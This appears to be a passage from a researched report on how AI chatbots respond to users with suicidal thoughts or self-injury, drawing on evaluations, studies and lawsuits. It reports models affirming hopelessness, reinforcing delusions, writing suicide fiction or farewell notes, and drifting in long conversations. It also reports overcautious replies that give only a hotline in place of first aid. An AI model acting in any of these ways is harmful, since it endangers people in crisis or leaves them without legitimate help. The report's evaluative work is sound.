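| Reported such thoughts at the start | 81 (13.0%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| Reached by a clinician after an alert | 25 of 81 (31%) | 73 of 172 (42%) |
| Had such thoughts at the start and answered again after 30 days | 47 | 83 |
| No longer reported such thoughts | 22 of 47 (47%) | 45 of 83 (54%) |

About half of the people who answered again no longer reported these thoughts. The study had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often fade by themselves, so the results cannot show whether Sona or the phone calls helped. Nearly 40% of those who had reported such thoughts did not answer the second time, and the study's outcomes did not include suicide attempts.

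Clinicians made their first call about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but they never reached most of the people they called, even after adding text messages for the second group. Many of the people they failed to reach kept talking to the chatbot, including 48 of 56 in the first group and 55 of 99 in the second. Glasner and colleagues caution that continued use does not show that someone is safe. But a chatbot can stay in contact with people who don't answer a clinician's call, so the quality of its replies still matters after it sends an alert.

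Only one of the 71 full risk assessments in the second group found current suicidal thoughts. The clinician could not reach the person's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service to check on the person, which it did with the local police. The person denied any intent to die and stayed at home. In interviews, seven people who had triggered alerts generally welcomed the contact, but several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning that a clinician might call. One suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up instead of in the terms of service.

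### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test of how assistants behave in these conversations. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations between AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

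Software played 157 invented users, many designed as difficult cases, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Half the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the other half are exploratory, so clinicians are less sure how much harm they do. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic made the invented users more realistic by sending Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves.

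Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and connected users with human support more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania much less: the newest models did so in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

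"Almost never" can still mean many failures when so many people use these products. If Transluce divided its conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. A model that never made a particular mistake in 650 conversations could still make it as often as about once in 200, by the usual 95% standard. If 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, that rate would affect about 7,000 of them each week. The real figure is probably lower because so many of the invented users were difficult cases.

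The remaining problems mostly appeared when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models often agreed to write fiction about suicide even when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. In the few remaining cases where a model helped someone prepare to die, it tended to help with writing, such as a farewell note to loved ones. Axios reports that a friend showed Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing. In it, Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react.

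Transluce identified creative writing as a grey area during the evaluation, so its results measure how often models do it, not how much harm this causes. The worry is that a model will start writing despite good evidence that the user is in distress.

Axios reports that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful content in the same reply, for example by urging the user to seek support and then supplying the material they asked for. The helpful part does not cancel out the harmful part. This is still an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the material without expressing any concern, but a test that only checks for a crisis number would pass a reply that mixes the two.

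Transluce also found that, apart from their banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the interfaces for software developers. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be in the models themselves, so it should also benefit people who use apps that other companies build on them.

Invented users may not write like real ones, even when test designers draw on anonymised data. Stamatis and Hull (2026) raise this objection to earlier safety tests. They examined more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Stamatis works at Slingshot AI, which develops AI for that purpose and so has an interest in the results.

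### Agreement, drift and long conversations

An assistant can withhold all information about self-harm methods and still make someone feel worse. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes how this could happen to a person with depression. The user expresses hopelessness and self-blame, and the chatbot agrees or calls their withdrawal from other people understandable. The user feels understood but withdraws further, then returns with the same thoughts, and the chatbot affirms them again.

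Sympathy turns into agreement when the assistant affirms the person's predictions as well as their feelings. If the man who lost his job writes that he feels worthless, the assistant can accept that he feels that way. If he writes that nobody will ever hire him again, replying "You've tried everything" would endorse a prediction that neither of them can check. "It must be hard to imagine anyone saying yes after so many rejections" is just as kind and doesn't endorse the prediction.

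Weilnhammer and colleagues tested nine models in 810 simulated conversations. They combined five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking agreement or emotional closeness, and ran each combination three times with each model. Another AI model rated every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

The ratings tended to get worse as the conversations went on, though more gradually for users with depression than for those with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated early or gradually, and others deteriorated and then recovered. When depressed users presented their suffering as meaningful or admirable, the models were more likely to enable self-harm. Newer models were generally safer, except for xAI's Grok.

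Part of the deterioration may have come from the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to probe for weaknesses, so it may have pressed harder with each message. It also got the best safety score of the nine models, possibly because a model responds better to a user that writes the way it does. Two different AI judges gave very similar ratings, but their agreement can't correct for a bias in how the simulated users wrote.

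Drift also has a plausible technical cause, which may help explain why OpenAI's safeguards weaken in long conversations. A language model generates each reply to fit the conversation so far, so after a hundred gloomy messages, another gloomy one fits well. The developer's instructions also make up a much smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

Some people write to a chatbot every day for months, but existing tests barely cover conversations of that length. The test conversations in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study stopped after at most ten exchanges. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides.

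A separate program that took no part in the conversation can help by reviewing it, as Sona's does after each conversation ends. In a test on conversations labelled by clinicians, Sona's program flagged all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. Those were test conversations, so it may be less accurate with real users. An assistant can also ask about safety again after a while.

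Developers can't prevent every harm by making assistants less warm. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that some kinds of harm increased as others decreased, so a model trained to discourage emotional reliance might become dismissive.

### Dependence and the people left out

An assistant is always available and doesn't get tired, which makes it useful at one in the morning and easy to rely on afterwards. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe another loop, in which a user who fears abandonment asks whether the chatbot really cares. The chatbot responds with strong reassurance, the relief soon fades, and the user comes back for more.

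Whether chatbots replace human company or encourage it is still unsettled. In a survey of Replika users, thirty credited it with preventing a suicide attempt. Of these, 37% said it had stimulated their relationships with people and 13% said it had displaced them. Among the other users, the figures were 23% and 8%. But at least half of each group reported neither effect, and people who have grown isolated may not recognise that a chatbot contributed. One participant described being dependent on Replika for their mental health.

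Many young people keep their use of chatbots private. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used one for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), 63% of these users had told nobody they did this, and 92% had found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Some of the 63% may have told a friend about the problem without mentioning the chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many young people are struggling alone.

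Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how complete the secrecy can be. She was 29, had worked as a public health policy analyst and was looking for a new job when her anxiety and sleep got worse in late 2024. Chatterjee reports that Rottenberg told her parents she was depressed, but confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on her laptop.

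ChatGPT suggested 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be right, but nobody can know whether she would have spoken to someone else, and many people with suicidal thoughts told nobody long before chatbots existed. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, and she now campaigns for changes in the AI industry.

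Rottenberg already had a therapist, a close friend and parents who knew something was wrong, so a crisis number was only part of what she needed. An assistant in that position can ask, "Does your therapist know about this?" If not, it can ask what makes it hard to tell them, offer to help write two sentences to send before the next appointment, and ask later whether the person sent them.

Many other people may be in a similar position. Of the Sona users whom clinicians reached after an alert, 72% in the first group and at least 60% in the second were already getting mental health care. The study doesn't report how many had told the people treating them about their suicidal thoughts, but an assistant can easily ask a user this.

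### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Other families have gone to court. In October 2026, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, which followed three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that left him with a hopeless view of life. It also alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are inadequate and that OpenAI designed the product to keep people using it. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems.

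These allegations come from one side. If they are accurate, the case involves agreement and drift more than method detail, and a filter that checked only for questions about methods could have missed it. Even without a known history, the conversations may not have been the only cause.

In an earlier case, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped their son to end his life. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, said he had misused it in breach of OpenAI's terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is correct, it doesn't cover what else ChatGPT wrote to him.

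More recently, an OpenAI spokesperson told Chatterjee that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs and to refuse requests for harmful information.

The litigation is still growing. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in June 2026 over her daughter's death, and Florida has also sued. The San Francisco Superior Court is coordinating many of the private cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib case to join them, along with two suits by people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis and who are now recovering.

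Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because people helped by a chatbot have no reason to sue and some bereaved families choose not to. But they can reveal whole conversations, which almost no researcher has been able to study alongside what happened to the person afterwards.

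## Questions about self-injury without suicidal intent

Many people who ask about hurting themselves don't want to die, but most tests of assistants involve a user who does, and the families suing OpenAI lost someone to suicide. *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury*, by Taylor, Jomar and colleagues, cites an estimate that 13% to 17% of adolescents and young adults have injured themselves without suicidal intent at some point. They may ask an assistant how to injure themselves, how to hide it, how to do it more safely, what to do instead or how to treat a wound, and the assistant can answer some of these questions fully.

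### Why people injure themselves

Taylor and colleagues pooled 46 studies that asked people why they self-injured. Between 63% and 78% said they did it to manage emotions, for example to escape a distressing feeling or to feel something when they were numb. Between 33% and 56% gave a reason that involved other people, such as showing how distressed they were. *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* reports that at least half of people who self-injure mention self-punishment as a reason. The percentages overlap because most people have several reasons. They are also self-reported, and people may find it easier to admit to wanting relief than to wanting a reaction from someone else.

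The reason a person self-injures affects what help is useful. Someone overwhelmed by a feeling needs a way to get through the next half hour, while someone who believes they deserve pain may see no point in a distraction. The University of Manchester's *Self injury more about coping than a cry for help* suggests emotion-focused therapies for people who struggle to cope with feelings, and compassion-focused therapy for self-criticism and shame. A person who injures themselves to show distress may need help putting it into words. An assistant can ask, "What does it do for you when you hurt yourself?"

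### Suicide risk and the wrong phone number

Self-injury is a warning sign for suicide even when the person doesn't want to die. Taylor and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 4.27 for later suicidal behaviour. If 2% of people who had never self-injured went on to suicidal behaviour, that ratio would imply that about 8% of people who had self-injured would do so. Most people who self-injured would still not go on to suicidal behaviour.

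The risk is higher among children who start early. *Developmental Trajectories of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Risk for Suicide Attempt* (Thompson, Sarkisian and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,524 American children with a history of self-injury, from about age 10 to age 14. By the end, 20% had attempted suicide at least once, according to the child or a parent. Some of those attempts may have come before the self-injury, so the figure doesn't show that self-injury led to the attempts. Self-injury was not a lasting pattern for most of the children, as 87% reported it at only one assessment.

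Self-injury might raise the risk of suicide by getting people used to pain, or both might result from the same depression or family conflict. Some people also injure themselves to keep from attempting suicide. In *Anti-Suicide Function of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury in Female Inpatient Adolescents*, 18 of 56 hospitalized girls (32%) gave this as a reason. So someone who truthfully says they weren't trying to die may still be having suicidal thoughts. An assistant should ask directly about suicide and then return to what the person wanted to know.

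A suicide hotline can seem irrelevant to someone who self-injures to get through an evening. In one of Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 test questions, a user wanted to ease emotional pain and specifically did not want to die, but ChatGPT still offered a suicide line. Being given the number may also frighten people. Thompson and colleagues note that research participants sometimes hide self-injury because they fear stigma or the safety procedures that might follow.

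The 988 number can still be useful if the assistant explains who it is for. The line takes calls about any emotional distress, so the assistant could write, "You don't have to be suicidal to contact them. They talk with people who feel like hurting themselves, too." A doctor, a school counsellor or a friend may be a better first choice for someone who isn't in immediate danger.

### Requests for ways to self-injure

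Nobody has tested what happens after an assistant explains how to self-injure. The nearest evidence concerns images, videos and websites about self-harm. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies and found evidence of harm in all of them, including stronger urges and more severe self-harm. Nine also found benefits, such as feeling less alone or looking at an image instead of self-injuring. In one study of 89 message-board posts about a gallery of self-harm images, 52% described the images as unhelpful and 45% as helpful.

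None of the 15 studies established that the images caused the harm. People who already self-injure may be more likely to look for them, which would produce the same association. Rachel Moseley, a psychologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, raised this objection but also explained how images might do harm. Most people never self-injure, partly because they don't think of it, others disapprove, and they dislike pain and wounds. Images can weaken all these barriers. Calm instructions from an assistant might weaken at least the first two.

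Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, address part of the problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers* describes a survey of 729 American adults under 30. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were more likely to report harming themselves a month later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier self-harm. The participants knew the survey was partly about suicide, so it may have attracted people already worried about the subject.

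A larger and more recent panel study looked at websites that young people thought encouraged suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, questioned 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice, about a year apart. This table covers those who reported no self-injury in the two weeks before the first survey:

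| When they reported seeing such sites | Estimated share self-injuring a year later | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither survey | 10.2% | Comparison group |
| First survey only | 15.9% | 1.68 (0.90 to 3.13) |
| Second survey only | 20.6% | 2.32 (1.30 to 4.15) |
| Both surveys | 25.7% | 3.14 (2.05 to 4.80) |

The estimates adjust for age, sex, depression and several other differences between the groups, but reverse causation is still possible. The second survey asked about websites seen in the past year, so someone could have begun to self-injure during that year and then looked for such sites. That can't explain the whole pattern, because participants who reported such sites in both surveys had the highest rate of self-injury, and they had already seen some sites before the first survey. But the study counted even participants with a long history of self-injury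 as free of it after two weeks without an episode, so earlier self-injury may have led some of this group to the sites.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that visiting these sites may be a sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of self-injury. But a developer doesn't need proof of causation to withhold instructions, because some of the people asking are at risk and the others lose very little without them.

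### Requests for ways to hide it

Advice on hiding fresh injuries is also method detail, and OpenAI tells its models not to help teenagers conceal harm. No study has measured the effects of such advice. The case against giving it is that a parent, friend or teacher who notices an injury may be the first person to offer help, and hiding the injury makes them less likely to notice it.

An assistant should still take the wish for privacy seriously. Among young people in the website study who had already seen such sites, those who said they went there for privacy had about three times the odds of reporting them again a year later, and those who knew nobody offline to ask had two and a half times the odds. If an assistant replies only "tell your parents", someone like this may stop talking to it, and telling a violent parent could be dangerous. The assistant can instead ask what the person fears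 would happen, help them think of a safer adult and help them draft a first sentence, such as "I've been hurting myself and I don't want you to panic."

Questions about healed scars need different treatment, because scars can stay visible for years after someone has stopped self-injuring. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. Among those whose posts had been removed for showing their scars, about 90% said the removal had been harmful or extremely harmful to them at the time. The respondents were volunteers, mostly young women and girls, but the finding is a good reason not to treat every mention of scars as dangerous.

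An assistant can help someone decide what to say when a colleague asks about a scar, and it can tell them that a doctor can discuss treatment. It can't check whether an injury has healed, so it should leave advice on covering marks to a doctor or a skin-camouflage service.

### Treating a wound

An assistant should fully answer a question about treating an existing wound, because withholding first aid can't prevent an injury that has already happened. It can explain how to stop bleeding, clean and cover the wound, and recognise infection. It should also say which wounds need medical care straight away, such as those that gape, feel numb or keep bleeding under steady pressure. Anyone who has swallowed something harmful should call a poison centre or emergency services immediately, even if they feel well. The assistant doesn't need to know how the injury happened to give this advice.

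Many people already look for this information online, and what they find can be poor. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 40 first-aid videos for people who self-injure, with more than 157,000 views in total. Few of the videos encouraged viewers to get help for the self-harm itself, and several mixed first aid with instructions for injuring oneself "safely".

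Good first-aid advice could still lead someone to treat a wound alone when they need a nurse. NICE's *Evidence review for harm minimisation strategies* (2022) raises this risk and concludes that information on aftercare should also encourage people to seek help. Shame keeps some people away from hospital, so an assistant could offer to help write a short explanation to show at reception. If someone asks what to have ready before they injure themselves, the assistant should respond to the urge instead, because there may still be time to prevent the injury.

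### What to do instead

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is the main source of advice on resisting an urge to self-injure. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed it for people with very intense emotions. It teaches them to tolerate distress, manage their emotions, deal with other people and pay attention to the present without judging it. For these urges, Saltz and Leibowicz list cold temperatures, a short burst of intense exercise, slow breathing and relaxing the muscles in turn. The therapist also acknowledges that self-injury has served a purpose for the person, such as calming them.

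Saltz and Leibowicz describe DBT as one of the best-supported treatments for both suicide attempts and self-injury. NICE is more cautious, telling clinicians to "consider" a version of DBT for adolescents who self-harm often and have serious difficulty managing emotions. For adults, it makes the firmer recommendation to "offer" an intervention based on cognitive behavioural therapy, usually for 4 to 10 sessions. Taylor and colleagues add that DBT may suit people less well if they self-injure for reasons other than managing emotions.

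Trained staff deliver these treatments over weeks or months, so the evidence doesn't show that reading a list of skills in a chat has the same effect. But slow breathing is free and very unlikely to do harm. The assistant can offer one or two skills and ask what has helped before, since a long list is hard to use during an urge. It should leave out intense exercise if the person has mentioned an eating disorder.

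Suppose a student writes that she has argued with her mother, wants to hurt herself and needs something else to do. The assistant could reply, "I'm glad you asked before doing anything. Could you go and sit where other people are, away from anything you might hurt yourself with, and try breathing out slowly for a few minutes? Are you having any thoughts of suicide as well?" If the urge eases, the assistant can help her work out what to say to her mother.

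Substitute behaviours are more doubtful. These behaviours, such as holding ice or drawing lines on the skin, imitate part of self-injury without causing a wound. The NICE committee left them out of its recommendations because, in its members' experience, people who self-harm don't tend to find them useful. The behaviours can also remind people of self-harm, and some people regard them as self-harm. In the February 2026 samples, ChatGPT suggested both holding ice and drawing lines on the skin, and Gemini suggested holding ice.

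The committee had no trials to draw on, so its view is informed opinion, and some people may disagree with it from their own experience. The boundary is also unclear, because DBT uses cold too. For now, an assistant has no good reason to recommend substitutes first or to talk someone out of one that is harmless and works for them.

### The dispute over safer self-injury

Harm minimisation means reducing the damage from self-harm when a person can't yet stop. It can include distraction and wound care, but the controversy is mainly about teaching people to injure themselves in less dangerous ways. NICE searched for studies of any kind of harm minimisation published since 2000 and found none that met its criteria. Its guideline on self-harm, NG225, therefore makes no recommendation for or against "safer" self-harm.

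The NICE guideline allows other forms of harm minimisation, but clinicians should consider them only if the person is already in ongoing care and can't yet resist the urge to self-harm. The person, the wider clinical team and, where appropriate, the family should discuss and agree on the approach, which must be part of broader care aimed at recovery. Within those limits, professionals can discuss distraction, self-care, wound hygiene, the possible complications of self-harm, and how alcohol and drugs affect the urge.

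Supporters of safer techniques point out that some people will keep injuring themselves for a while whatever anyone advises. Making those injuries less dangerous could reduce infections, permanent damage and accidental deaths. A clinician willing to discuss the subject may also keep the trust of a patient who would otherwise stop talking about it. Members of the NICE committee had seen harm minimisation help people who self-harmed often, and they thought safer techniques could be useful to some of these people.

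Opponents worry that such advice will sound like permission, or like a sign that the professional has given up on recovery. The committee shared this concern about harm minimisation offered without other support, and thought it might encourage more self-harm, especially in people who had never self-harmed. Without studies, nobody can say whether these harms outweigh the injuries that safer techniques might prevent.

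An anonymous chat lacks almost everything that makes the advice defensible in a clinic. A clinician knows the patient's history, can examine the wounds and will see the patient again, so they can withdraw advice that makes things worse. An assistant may be talking to a 13-year-old who has never self-injured but has phrased the question as an experienced patient would. If it gives advice on technique, it is also offering harm minimisation as a standalone intervention, which NICE rules out even for professionals.

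Following this reasoning means withholding the advice from people who can't get care, some of whom will injure themselves anyway and might do less damage with it. But nobody has shown that the advice works, and an assistant can still offer these people first aid instructions, ways to get through the urge and help finding treatment. If a user already has a plan from a clinical team, the assistant can help them follow its coping steps and contact the team, but it should not add techniques of its own.

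Read strictly, NICE's conditions also apply to wound care and distraction, so an assistant that suggests either to a stranger goes beyond the guideline. This is easier to justify because the committee identified no risks from techniques that help people avoid or delay self-harm, and its concern about wound care was that people might not seek help. Information on complications needs more care. An assistant can say that self-injury may cause infection, scarring or lasting damage, but comparing the dangers of different injuries would give detail about methods.

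### How current tests treat self-injury

Tests of assistants rarely distinguish self-injury from suicide. Developers often put both in one category, such as "Suicide & Self-Harm" in Meta's safety filter. Saltz and Leibowicz also discuss the two together, because both often occur in the same people and an AI system can't easily tell what someone intends. But they say detailed guidance should separate self-injury from suicide. None of the evaluations they describe reports a separate score for self-injury.

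Newer studies have only partly filled this gap. *Risk and Refusal* reported separate results for a collection of posts about self-harm, but it sorted the posts by source, not by whether the writer wanted to die. RAND's 30 questions were all about suicide, and Transluce's invented users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

A combined score can hide opposite mistakes. A model that answers every question about wound care with only a suicide hotline may do well on a test that checks for referrals. Another model may give excellent support to suicidal users and still explain how to hide an injury. A useful test would score the five kinds of request separately and mark a model down for withholding first aid as well as for giving harmful instructions.
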